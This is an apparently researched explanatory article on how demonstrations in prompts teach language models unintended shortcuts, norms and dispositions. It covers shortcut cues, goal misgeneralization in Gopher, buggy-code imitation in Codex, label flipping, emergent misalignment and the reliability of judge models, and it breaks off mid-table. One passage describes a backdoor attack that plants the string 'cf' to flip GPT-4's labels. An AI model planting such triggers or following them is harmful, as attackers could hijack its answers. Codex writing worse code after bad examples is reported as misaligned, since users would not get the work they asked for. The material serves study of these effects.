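# How Examples in a Prompt Pass On Unintended Norms and Dispositions to Language Models

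## How examples in a prompt teach more than the author meant

A large language model takes a passage of text, called the prompt, and produces text that is likely to follow it. Many prompts contain worked examples, called demonstrations or shots, which are usually a few questions with their answers, placed before the question the user wants answered. In-context learning occurs when the text of a prompt changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights, the numbers set by training. The change lasts only as long as the text stays in the prompt.

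Examples in a prompt often save its author from writing out full instructions, but they can also pass on habits and attitudes the author didn't intend. Researchers have looked for this effect in examples that contain misleading cues, false answers, faulty code, flattery, bad advice, or harmless facts about a notorious person. They have also looked for it in long runs of harmful replies, mixtures of compliance with harmless and harmful requests, stereotyped or unbalanced selections of examples, and the stored past work of AI agents.

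### Shots, and the training behind the model

Much of the vocabulary for describing prompts with examples comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper presenting GPT-3. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction but no demonstrations, and a one-shot prompt includes one demonstration. For GPT-3, a few-shot prompt included as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no demonstrations, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several. "Few-shot" now usually means a handful of demonstrations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommends three to five.

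Newer models accept far longer prompts, which allows many-shot prompts with dozens to thousands of demonstrations, but the extra examples do not always help. In *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did better with many shots than with few on eight sets of hard reasoning tasks but gained nothing on academic benchmarks, perhaps because it already had the knowledge they require.

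Researchers have not settled whether a model learns a new task from the examples in a prompt or recognises one from its training. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, quotes a passage in which the GPT-3 researchers leave the question open. The distinction matters for unintended lessons because a familiar kind of text may lead the model to reproduce other things that accompanied it in training.

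Training has several stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights until it predicts a very large body of text well. The resulting model can continue a text but is an unreliable assistant. Post-training makes it more reliable in that role. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on conversations that show the answers they want. In preference optimization, they use pairs of answers to the same question, one marked as better, and adjust the weights to make the better one more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and the model learns to produce answers like those more often.

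A model's refusals of harmful requests come largely from post-training, so a prompt full of examples that comply with such requests works against that training. To find out which stage of post-training helps a model resist these examples, researchers need the model's intermediate versions. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026) compares two versions of OLMo 3.1, one from after supervised fine-tuning and one from after preference optimization.

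### Mapping, format and norm

Suppose a shop writes five demonstrations for a customer-service assistant, each a complaint with a reply. The shop was thinking about the mapping from question to answer, in which the replies grant a refund if the goods arrived broken and refuse it otherwise. The replies also share a format of two sentences ending with the shop's name. In every reply, the assistant takes the customer's word for what happened. This is a norm, a rule of conduct that the demonstrations appear to follow whether or not the shop wanted it. If the model then accepts false claims about history or medicine too, the tendency has become a disposition, one that shows across many different questions.

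Researchers have long disagreed about how much each part of a demonstration contributes. Dai and Patel cite Min and colleagues, who argued in 2022 that correct answers in the demonstrations often matter less than the range of possible answers, the kind of input and the overall format. They also cite Yoo and colleagues, who found that same year that correct answers can matter a good deal, depending on the model and the prompt.

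A model can follow the format of a prompt's examples without following their conduct, and vice versa. Dai and Patel put a fixed string of words at the start of every demonstrated reply, then checked separately whether the model copied the string and whether it complied with a harmful request. Some models copied the string but refused the request, while others complied without copying the string.

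Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, needed to distinguish a disposition from a habit of giving the same answer. Their demonstrations present a statement, ask whether the model would say such a thing, and give the answer that fits a persona, such as a psychopathic one. That answer is "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so a model that had learned only to answer "Yes" would match the persona only half the time.

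### Why the same examples fit several rules

No finite set of demonstrations singles out one rule. If each demonstration pairs a question with an answer, and a rule gets all of them right, then changing the rule's answer to any question outside the set produces a different rule that fits the demonstrations equally well. If *m* questions remain unseen and each has *k* possible answers, then *k*^*m* rules fit. With ten unseen yes-or-no questions, that is 1,024 rules.

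Most of these rules are absurd, and no one need worry that a model will adopt them. The trouble comes from the few that are simple and plausible and still wrong. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a toy case in which a program learns to book flights for a user, Alice, from her past choices. It scores each flight as a weighted sum of cost, number of stops and whether the flight is at night, and looks for weights under which the flights Alice took come out on top. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3: she dislikes expense, stops and night flights. The weights 1, −5 and 2 describe someone who likes expensive night flights. On one occasion Alice had three options:

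| Option | Cost | Stops | Night | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the wrong weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taken | 7 | 0 | yes | −10 | 9 |
| Declined | 4 | 1 | yes | −12 | 1 |
| Declined | 8 | 1 | no | −13 | 3 |

Both sets of weights fit the flight Alice took and her other recorded choice. But on a new list of flights, the program with the wrong weights books the one she would like least.

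### The Gopher experiment

In an early illustration with a language model, from the same paper, Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model that had not been trained with reinforcement learning. The prompt first described a computer system that evaluates arithmetic expressions with "zero or more unknown variables", asks for the value of any unknown, and gives the result once it has all the values. Ten sample dialogues followed, each with exactly two unknowns. In one, the user wants the value of *q* + *f*. The computer asks for *q* and receives 1, asks for *f* and receives 8, and answers 9.

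The researchers then tested Gopher on expressions with zero to three unknowns. For each number of unknowns, they randomly generated 100 prompts and measured the probability that Gopher would continue with a question ("What's ...") or a result ("The answer is ..."). Gopher handled one and three unknowns well, though neither had appeared in the dialogues. With no unknowns, it asked needless questions. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", received the reply 6, and answered 8. Given 9 − 8, it asked for the value of 8. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), a plain-language account of the work, reports that the model always asks the user at least one question before it answers.

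Two rules fit the ten dialogues, because every expression in them had at least one unknown. One rule is to ask for each unknown and then answer. The other is to do the same but always ask at least one question first, even when nothing is unknown. The opening description ruled out the second rule, since it covered expressions with no unknowns and called for questions only when there were some. But the ten examples influenced Gopher more than the description did.

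Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization: a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for an unintended purpose. In a forum discussion of the paper, *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?*, a reader objected that language models hardly have goals and that Gopher's question was faulty pattern-matching. The paper's definition is looser than the reader assumed, because it requires only that the behaviour can be viewed as carrying out some task well, not that the system has an inner aim. The label also matters little for the effect of demonstrations, since Gopher followed a rule of conduct that its examples supported but their writers had not intended.

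A better reason for caution is that the researchers designed this case to produce the failure. They say that they designed many of their examples this way, and that these examples give little information about how likely such failures are in practice. Gopher is also an old model, so its trouble with 6 + 2 is not a reliable guide to how current models behave.

One dialogue without unknowns would have contradicted the wrong rule, but *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) gives some reason to doubt that it would have changed what Gopher did. The researchers gave two GPT-3 models 16 demonstrations in which two features predicted the label equally well. In one set, positive film reviews were labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews 0, so the label could stand for the sentiment or the topic. They then tested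 the models on items where the two readings give different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews.

Both models leaned strongly towards sentiment. On tasks that compare two texts, the plain model tended to rely on surface features such as shared words, while the version with instruction tuning, a form of post-training, relied on meaning. A model's existing biases thus help determine which rule it infers from the examples. Si and colleagues also added demonstrations that fitted only the less obvious rule. Averaged over tasks, the instruction-tuned model's use of that rule rose from 30.5% of test items to 51.6%, but nearly half of its answers still followed the rule that the new examples had ruled out.

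### Who did not intend the lesson

Sometimes the author of a prompt overlooks a regularity in the examples. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) imitated this oversight by using long texts for one label and short texts for the other. The models generally began to use length as a cue at around eight examples, and the effect tended to grow with more. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* advises varying examples enough that Claude does not pick up "unintended patterns". This advice helps an author who reads the examples and can think of the patterns Claude might pick up.

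In other systems, software assembles the prompt by searching a store for examples that resemble the new question. This practice is common enough to have its own survey, *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (2024). Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* that example libraries, synthetic records of task runs, and replayed traces of an assistant's earlier work can each imply a policy for the model to continue. An oversight of this kind may come from a selection rule that looked sensible rather than from a person writing the prompt.

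Most of the evidence on dispositions, however, comes from experiments in which researchers plant bad behaviour in the prompt to see how far it spreads. Dai and Patel, for example, generated the compliant replies in their demonstrations with a copy of an open OpenAI model that had been altered so that it no longer refused. Planting examples lets researchers vary the amount of bad behaviour while keeping the rest of the prompt fixed, but it cannot show how often ordinary prompts contain anything similar.

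### How researchers measure the spread

Researchers ask a model the same test questions with and without demonstrations, because it may sometimes give a bad answer even without them. The questions should also lie outside the field that the demonstrations cover. If the demonstrations contain reckless investment advice, a model that answers a question about money recklessly may only be imitating the task it was shown, whereas a reckless answer about loneliness suggests that it has picked up a broader disposition.

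Liu and colleagues study emergent misalignment, in which a model exposed to bad behaviour in one narrow field gives harmful or hostile answers to harmless, unrelated questions. They began with an established list of 64 questions and removed every item close to finance, physical risk, medicine, illegality or acute personal vulnerability, leaving 35. Because some were near-duplicates, they also grouped the questions into 16 families and gave each family equal weight.

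Researchers then have to score thousands of free-text answers, usually with a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output. The judge in this experiment, Claude Opus 4.8, scored each answer from 0 to 100 on both alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence, so that gibberish wasn't counted.

To check the judge, people labelled 320 of the answers without knowing which prompt had produced them. The judge flagged 85.1% of the answers that people labelled misaligned (its sensitivity, *s*) and passed 98.9% of the rest (its specificity, *c*). If these rates are the same with and without demonstrations, the measured gap between the two conditions equals the true gap times *s* + *c* − 1, here 0.84. A true gap of 30 points would be measured as about 25. In a further audit of 80 answers that deliberately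 included borderline cases, a human rater confirmed all 14 that the judge had flagged and found another 20 misaligned answers that it had missed.

If a judge model errs toward leniency, such findings are conservative, but evaluators have to verify that leniency on each task. Agreement among several judges is not enough, because judges can all err in the same direction. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four judge models were all more lenient than the stricter of the clinicians who rated the same 50 answers. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) lists other known faults, including a preference for a model's own output and criteria that drift during an assessment.

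High agreement with people can mislead too. If 95 of 100 answers are safe, a judge that calls every answer safe agrees with the human labels 95% of the time but misses every unsafe one. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. It is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the chance agreement, and it gives this judge a score of zero. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judge models in about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, a set of paired answers with human preferences, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges agree less on interpretive criteria such as safety, and that raw agreement looks high when nearly all labels are the same.

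Some older worries about bias in judges have faded or do not apply. Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for longer answers in any of the 21 judges. Two judges gave highly repeatable verdicts but clearly favoured an answer for its position in the pair. That bias does not arise when a judge grades one answer at a time.

Scoring is easier when the question is narrower. Dai and Patel gave each model 1,404 harmful requests, drawn from a different pool than the demonstrations, and used a model called WildGuard to judge only whether each reply was a refusal. Their compliance rate is the share of requests the model did not refuse, so a vague or useless reply counts as compliance. Bigelow and colleagues needed no judge because they measured the probabilities the model assigns to "Yes" and "No". Those probabilities need no interpretation, but they cover only the choice between two words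 and don't show what the model would write if a user asked for advice.

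## Shortcuts learned from cues in the examples

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer within the demonstrations but is not part of the intended task. Suppose a restaurant wants a model to sort its reviews into positive and negative, and writes a prompt with four demonstrations:

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| Came in on Tuesday and the soup was superb. | Positive |
| Tuesday lunch, and the staff were lovely. | Positive |
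| The fish was cold and the bill was wrong. | Negative |
| We waited an hour for stale bread. | Negative |

Both satisfied customers happened to come on a Tuesday. The restaurant intended the examples to show a rule about praise and complaint, but they fit equally well with the rule that a review is positive if it contains the word "Tuesday" and negative if it does not. Some new reviews would get different labels under the two rules.

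| New review | Intended rule | "Tuesday" rule |
|---|---|---|
| On Tuesday the cake was wonderful. | Positive | Positive |
| Tuesday's stew was burnt. | Negative | Positive |
| The lamb was perfect. | Positive | Negative |

The cake review cannot show which rule the model follows. If the restaurant tested its prompt only on reviews in which Tuesday and praise still appeared together, a model that used the shortcut would get every label right.

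A filter can create the same coincidence in a large dataset. In a fine-tuning experiment, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) kept only positive restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance and negative ones that didn't. A model trained on about 4,000 of these reviews learned to predict a positive label when "ambiance" appeared. Fine-tuning stored this shortcut in the model's weights, but software that picks examples for a prompt could accidentally apply a similar filter.

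Both the meaning of a review and the cue can shift a model's estimate of how likely each label is to come next, so the model need not follow one rule outright. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "burnt" makes the negative label four times as likely as the positive one, while the pattern in the demonstrations makes the positive label six times as likely after "Tuesday". If the two effects multiply, the odds are 6 to 4 for positive, and the model mislabels the stew review. If a furious review instead makes the negative label twenty times as likely, the odds are 20 to 6 for negative, and the model still labels it correctly despite the cue. A shortcut of this kind therefore causes most of its errors on mild or ambiguous reviews.

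### Planted words and sentences

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, planted cues like this. They tested two sizes of GPT-2 and four of OPT, an open family of models, on film reviews, product reviews and offensive posts. Each prompt had four demonstrations, and they added a cue to the end of every demonstration that had one chosen label. The cue was either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They then added the same cue to test items whose true label was the other one, so a model relying on the cue would answer wrongly.

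With a single word as the cue, the larger GPT-2 model's accuracy on one set of film reviews fell from 63.5% to 22.0%. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the cue led the model to choose the wrong label rather than just making its answers more random. The cue had to appear in both the demonstrations and the test items to have this effect. When it appeared only in the demonstrations, accuracy mostly changed by less than 5 points, and when it appeared only in the test items, by less than 4.

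Tang and colleagues report that larger models rely on shortcuts more, and they call these models lazy learners. Their own figures give this only partial support. Averaged over the four datasets, the OPT models did as follows:

| Model | Accuracy without the cue | Points lost to the word | Points lost to the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 84.1% | 8.8 | 29.6 |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 82.7% | 5.4 | 30.9 |
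| OPT, 6.7 billion | 86.8% | 9.4 | 29.5 |
| OPT, 13 billion | 90.0% | 18.9 | 32.9 |

Only the largest model stands out when the cue is the word. Size makes little difference with the sentence, and the largest model even lost the fewest points on product reviews. In another test, the models had to extract the name of a film's director. The researchers marked the director's name in the demonstrations but an actor's name in the test item. When the mark was a word, the smallest OPT model lost 15.6 points and the largest lost 6.6.

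The contrast looks greater between the GPT-2 models, where the word lowered the average score by 1.0 point in the small model and 33.7 points in the large one. But the small model scored only 50% to 52% even without a cue, so it had learned almost nothing from the demonstrations and had hardly learned the shortcut.

Some other findings matter more to someone writing a prompt. A cue did more harm in a fixed position than in a random one, and it did the most harm at the end of the text. Repeating the cue increased the loss, while increasing the number of demonstrations from two up to eight generally reduced it. Choosing the demonstrations that scored best on ordinary test items did not help. The restaurant example would lead one to expect this, because ordinary items may not distinguish between the two rules.

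In a prompt with eight demonstrations, a cue in one of them caused a larger loss than a cue in four. This is odd because the cue always went with the same label in both prompts, and four cases are better evidence than one. A model that weighed evidence sensibly should have shown the reverse. The safest reading is that a single coincidence can be enough to teach a shortcut, at least in models of this size.

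A stray sentence at the end of a review is artificial and people would notice it, so Tang and colleagues also rewrote the examples for one label in the style of Shakespeare or the Bible. The models used the style as a shortcut too. A difference in style could easily arise by accident, for example if one employee wrote all the positive examples and another wrote all the negative ones.

### When the model already knows the task

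The GPT-3 models that Si and colleagues tested preferred sentiment not only to topic but also to shallower cues: the length of the review, its final punctuation mark, a word in capitals, or the presence of "food" or "nice". When one of these cues conflicted with the sentiment, the instruction-tuned version followed sentiment about 98% of the time or more, and the plain version did so 92% to 98% of the time.

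The "food" and "nice" tests resemble the restaurant's problem with Tuesday, and their result seems to contradict the OPT result. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell why. GPT-3 is far larger than the OPT models tested, its prompts had 16 demonstrations instead of four, and its cues were ordinary parts of the text instead of the same string added to the end. Still, if size alone made models rely more on shortcuts, GPT-3 should have relied on them more than OPT did, not less.

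The plain GPT-3 lost this advantage on harder tasks. One was natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. When the example labels matched both the correct inference and the genre of the text, such as government documents or fiction, the plain model followed genre on 88.5% of test items where the two rules gave different answers. When the labels matched word overlap between the sentences instead of genre, it followed overlap on 69.5%. The figures for the instruction-tuned model were 34.1% and 39.2%. When classifying comments for toxicity, neither model clearly favoured toxicity over the competing features. Models seem more likely to follow a cue when they don't readily recognise the intended task.

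### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In *DecodingTrust*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on natural language inference with six grammatical cues. One cue was a statement placed inside a larger sentence. "The professors knew that the students ran" implies that the students ran, but "The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted" does not imply that the tourists shouted. Both sentences have the same construction, so the construction alone is not a reliable guide to whether the statement follows.

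To make the construction look like a reliable cue, the researchers used eight demonstrations that contained it, all with the same label, and eight without it, all with the opposite label. They then tested the models on 2,000 sentence pairs that all contained the construction, half with each label. A model that followed the cue would give every pair the same answer and score 50%.

This happened to GPT-4 when the construction always appeared with "does not follow" in the demonstrations. It scored 51%, and its accuracy on one kind of pair was 98 points higher than on the other. But both models were already bad at these pairs without demonstrations, when GPT-3.5 scored 59% and GPT-4 scored 58%. The demonstrations that lowered GPT-4's score raised GPT-3.5's to 78%. With three of the other constructions, GPT-4 still scored 100% when given the same kind of one-sided prompt. Wang and colleagues conclude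 that GPT-3.5 is more easily misled, although GPT-4 had the worst single case.

The cause of these errors is hard to identify because the demonstrations with the construction came from one dataset and those without it came from another. Any difference between the datasets, such as subject matter or sentence length, also predicted the label, so a misled model may have relied on one of those differences instead of the grammar.

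A second experiment in the same evaluation used a backdoor, a cue that an attacker plants to control the answer. The researchers took 16 negative film reviews, inserted the meaningless string "cf" into eight of them and relabelled those eight as positive. GPT-4 gave the attacker's label to 89% of test reviews that contained the string, compared with 30% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was right on 95% of reviews without the string, so its accuracy on ordinary reviews would not have revealed the backdoor.

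The researchers also tried a random mixture of 16 positive and negative reviews, again marking eight with the string and labelling them positive. The attack on GPT-4 then succeeded far less often, only 11% of the time. About half of the marked reviews would have been positive anyway, so sentiment still explained most of the labels. In the all-negative prompt, only the string could explain why half the reviews were labelled positive. GPT-4's greater vulnerability may therefore come from the same ability that makes it good at learning from examples.

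GPT-2, OPT, GPT-3 and GPT-4 are now old models, so their figures are best read as evidence of how shortcuts work, not of how often a model released in 2026 will take one. However, the 2025 experiment with text length found the same kind of shortcut.

### Whether the labels have to be right

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found that replacing the correct labels in a prompt's demonstrations with random ones lowered models' scores only slightly. This is surprising if a model can pick up an accidental link between a word and a label, since its performance should then depend heavily on whether the labels are correct. The researchers tested six models, from GPT-2 to GPT-3, on up to 26 datasets, with 16 demonstrations in each prompt. Scores fell by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks.

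Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the demonstration texts with random sentences from elsewhere reduced them by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and replacing the labels with random English words reduced them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. Demonstrations that did not pair texts with labels worked about as well as no demonstrations, or worse. Min and colleagues argue that the models had already learned how to do these tasks in pretraining, so they did not need the demonstrations to learn which label belongs to which text.

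Yoo and colleagues replied in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) that averages over many datasets hide large differences. They varied the share of correct labels in the prompt and fitted a straight line to the results:

*y* = β₀ + β₁*s*

Here *y* is the model's accuracy, *s* is the percentage of correct labels, and the slope β₁ measures how sensitive the model is to wrong labels. In the paper's own set-up, the slope over 17 datasets was 0.309, so going from all correct labels to all wrong ones would lower accuracy by about 31 points. On a hate speech dataset, the slope reached 0.815, and for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the accuracy gap between all correct and all wrong labels was as large as 80 points.

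Part of the disagreement comes from comparing random labels with labels that are all wrong. A slope of 0.309 implies a loss of about 31 points when every label is wrong, but about 15 when labels are random, because a random label is right half the time if there are two options. Min and colleagues also tried making every label wrong, and GPT-J then lost nearly 10% on classification. They acknowledge that results vary by dataset, and in their most extreme case random labels caused a loss of almost 14 points.

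How a researcher gets an answer from the model also matters. The direct method picks the label that is most likely given the text, while the channel method picks the label that makes the text most likely. Min and colleagues used both, and Yoo and colleagues found that the channel method makes a model less sensitive to wrong labels.

Task difficulty explains more of the variation in sensitivity to label correctness. Yoo and colleagues found that sensitivity was lowest on tasks where the model could barely beat guessing even with correct labels, so wrong labels could hardly lower its accuracy. At the other extreme, a model that can already recognize a positive film review can classify reviews correctly despite a few wrong labels. Labels should matter most for tasks between these extremes, which the model can learn from the prompt but can't already do.

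A model's size affects how much it relies on the prompt over what it learned in training. Si and colleagues cite *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei and colleagues, 2023) for the finding that only larger models can follow flipped labels, as when every positive review in the prompt is labelled "negative". A small model may keep labelling praise as positive because it cannot override its training, while a larger one follows the examples. GPT-4 followed the string "cf" more than GPT-3.5 did, which fits this pattern.

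How the demonstrations are chosen also matters. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) selected demonstrations that resembled the test item, as many retrieval systems do, and found that random labels then clearly hurt performance on almost every dataset. The model probably relies on these labels because the label of a near-identical example is a good guide to the answer. A mislabelled record in a store of examples could therefore do the most harm on the questions it resembles.

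A model can still learn shortcuts on a familiar task. The planted words and sentences misled OPT when it classified film reviews, one of the most familiar tasks, even though every label in those prompts was correct.

### The most frequent label and the latest one

Demonstrations can bias the answer even when their texts contain no cue. Si and colleagues point to two biases that Zhao and colleagues described in 2021. Majority-label bias is a tendency to give the label that appears most often in the demonstrations, and recency bias is a tendency to favour the labels that appear last. If the restaurant had used three positive reviews and one negative, the model might have favoured "positive" regardless of the new review. The restaurant's actual prompt has balanced labels, but both negative reviews come at the end, which might push the model towards "negative" and partly hide the effect of "Tuesday".

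To keep these biases out of their results, Si and colleagues used eight demonstrations of each label, put them in random order and applied calibration. This method, from Zhao and colleagues, adjusts the probabilities of the label words to offset the model's general bias towards one of them. When Yoo and colleagues applied calibration to GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX, the models became less sensitive to wrong labels and generally more accurate.

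A cue's position may matter in the same way as a label's, but the evidence from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is inconsistent. Wang and colleagues write that backdoored examples mislead both models more when placed close to the test item, but their figures show the opposite. For GPT-3.5, the attack succeeded 62% of the time when the backdoored examples came first and 6% when they came last.

The order of the demonstrations matters less in longer prompts, but it still has an influence. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2025) found that shuffling 1,000 demonstrations changed less than half as many of the model's answers as shuffling ten. Grouping the demonstrations by label did almost no harm in short prompts, but with 1,169 demonstrations it lowered the accuracy of a version of Llama 2 by 25.7 points. Someone who pastes a spreadsheet sorted by label into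 a long prompt would produce this arrangement without thinking about it.

Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, found a smaller effect from ordinary shuffling. They asked the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to sort banking questions into 77 categories, and its accuracy varied by 2% to 3% over ten random orders. They also found that giving every category the same number of demonstrations worked worse than drawing from the whole dataset without balancing the categories. The researchers caution that some of the gain may come from the frequent categories, so this is not clear evidence against balancing the labels. A model with a majority-label bias would do well on the frequent categories and worse on the rare ones, and overall accuracy would not show it.

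### Removing a shortcut

The obvious remedies are to tell the model what the task is or to add examples in which the coincidence doesn't hold, such as a complaint about a Tuesday. Si and colleagues tested both of these and two others: using label words that name the intended feature instead of 1 and 0, and adding a fixed sentence after each demonstration's text to explain its label. The table gives the share of test items on which each version of GPT-3 followed the intended rule when a competing feature suggested the opposite label, so 50% means no preference. The averages exclude sentiment, where both models already followed the intended rule.

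| Change to the prompt | Plain GPT-3 | Instruction-tuned GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 59.1% |
| Meaningful label words | 51.4% | 66.2% |
| Instruction | 41.1% | 71.3% |
| Explanation with each example | 53.9% | 66.0% |
| Half the examples break the coincidence | 52.4% | 68.5% |

An instruction did almost nothing for the plain model but was the best remedy for the instruction-tuned one, which more closely resembles today's assistants. Even with the instruction, the instruction-tuned model followed the competing feature on more than a quarter of the items. When eight of the 16 demonstrations broke the coincidence, far more than a careful author would usually add, the plain model followed the two rules about equally often.

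How well a remedy works depends on the rule the prompt's writer wants the model to follow. Si and colleagues also tried to move the instruction-tuned model away from sentiment, and it adopted a rule about meaning far more readily than one about punctuation. When the intended rule was whether a review concerned a film or a restaurant, either an instruction or a set of disambiguating examples got the model to follow it about 99% of the time. When the rule was whether the review ended in an exclamation mark or a full stop, the same kind of examples raised its use only from 0.9% of items to 2.0%. An instruction raised it to about 15%, and explanations with each example raised it to roughly half.

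A well-chosen counterexample can greatly improve accuracy. Wang and colleagues took a prompt with 16 demonstrations and added one more, a sentence almost identical to the test item but with the opposite label. On a question about a subtle point of grammar, this raised GPT-4's accuracy from 54% to 87% and GPT-3.5's from 52% to 84%, although the researchers had wondered whether the models would just copy the added example's label. The near-identical pair shows which small difference decides the answer. But the researchers built the extra example around the test item, which someone writing a fixed prompt can't do without knowing what users will ask.

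A general warning can be given without knowing the misleading cue in advance. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested such a warning on models that interpret images, asking them to describe any misleading features in a picture and then answer without relying on them. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 42.9% to 58.1% on groups of images with such features, but fell from 80.5% to 78.6% on images without them. Asking the models to reason step by step made no significant difference. These shortcuts came from training rather than from demonstrations, so the warning might work better or worse against a cue like "Tuesday", which first appears in the prompt.

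## False answers and faulty code given as examples

Every label in the restaurant's prompt was right, and the trouble came from a coincidence. Other prompts contain examples that are wrong, such as a function with a bug or a vegetable labelled as a sport. If a model can do the task correctly without such examples, the errors it makes after seeing them suggest that it is imitating the examples rather than lacking the ability.

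### Codex and subtle bugs

OpenAI's Codex was a GPT model further trained on public Python code, and its descendants powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested whether faulty code in a prompt made Codex write worse code. They used 158 short programming problems, each with a description of the function to write and a set of automatic tests. For 30 of the problems, they also wrote a solution with a subtle bug.

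One of these functions should list the planets that orbit between two given planets. The buggy version works if the first planet is closer to the Sun, but given Earth and then Mercury, it returns an empty list instead of Venus. The researchers chose common bugs, such as off-by-one errors and single-character slips. Code with these bugs often runs without an error message.

Each prompt contained three correct solutions, three buggy ones or none at all, followed by a new problem. Codex wrote buggier code after the buggy solutions than after the correct ones, and this gap was wider in larger models. Adding a comment that told Codex to "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs" helped only a little.

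*Inverse Scaling* (2023), a paper on tasks where larger models do worse, points out that larger Codex models still wrote more correct code overall, even after buggy examples. With invented numbers, a small model might solve 12% of problems after correct examples and 10% after buggy ones, while a large model solves 30% and 22%. The large model does better in both cases, but its accuracy drops more. The paper's explanation is that buggy code in the training data tends to be followed by more buggy code, so a model that predicts bugs after bugs may be imitating that data better.

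The buggy solutions were for different problems, so there was usually no single mistake for Codex to copy. It may instead have picked up a norm about how carefully to write code. The tests can't confirm this, because they checked only whether the new code worked, not whether its bugs resembled those in the prompt.

### Whether Codex could have done better

Chen and colleagues wanted to distinguish misalignment from incompetence. They define a model as misaligned if it gives one output when the user would prefer another, provided that it can produce the preferred output and can tell when the user wants each. Codex met the first condition, since it wrote code with fewer bugs after correct examples. For the second, they assumed that a little extra training would easily teach Codex to detect the instruction to write correct code. This is the weaker step in the argument because they did not test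 it.

The definition does not require the model to have intentions. The researchers say it is unclear to what extent a model like Codex can have them, and they put words such as "trying" in quotation marks. They say that Codex, because of its training, is better described as continuing the prompt than as helping the user.

The researchers think little of the effect came from Codex being confused by code unlike its training data, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had picked bugs that should be common there. A bigger problem is that Codex also wrote worse code with no examples than with correct ones, so some of the gap between the correct and buggy prompts comes from the help that good examples give, not the harm that bad ones do.

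Codex's weak response to the instruction is also poor evidence of how today's assistants would respond. These versions of Codex had no instruction tuning, and in Si and colleagues' tests, GPT-3 without instruction tuning barely responded to instructions either.

### Reading a model's answer partway through

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) examined the internal calculations of 11 models to see whether the right answer was available inside a model when it gave a wrong one, which the output alone doesn't show. The largest model had 20 billion parameters, and three of the 11 were instruction-tuned. The tasks came from 14 text classification datasets on subjects such as sentiment, hate speech and news topics.

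The researchers compared prompts that had only correct labels with prompts in which they had swapped the labels, so that all items of one kind received the same wrong label. In a toy word-sorting task, for example, every vegetable might be labeled "sport". With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower with swapped labels than with correct ones. It was 15 points lower with random labels and 12 points lower with an even mix of correct and swapped labels.

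GPT-J copied the false labels rather than just making more mistakes in general. On tasks with more than two labels, it chose the wrong label that the demonstrations supported about twice as often after 40 demonstrations as with none.

To see where this happened, the researchers used the fact that a model computes its answer in a series of layers. At each position in the text, the model holds a long list of numbers, and each layer adds something to it. After the last layer, a final step turns the list into a score for every possible next word. The logit lens is a method that applies this final step early:

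scores after layer ℓ = *W* · norm(*h*ℓ)

Here *h*ℓ is the list of numbers after layer ℓ, norm rescales it, and *W* is the matrix that the model normally uses only at the end. The scores show roughly what the model would answer if the remaining layers did nothing.

In the early layers, accuracy was similar whether the demonstrations were correct or incorrect. Accuracy in the two cases then diverged sharply. In GPT-J, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. In later layers, accuracy tended to rise with correct demonstrations and fall with incorrect ones. Halawi and colleagues call the fall "overthinking", because the model would have done better if it had stopped at an earlier layer.

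The table gives average accuracy over the 14 datasets for three of the models, with all their layers and with the late layers switched off.

| Model | False labels, all layers | False labels, late layers off | Correct labels, all layers | Correct labels, late layers off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
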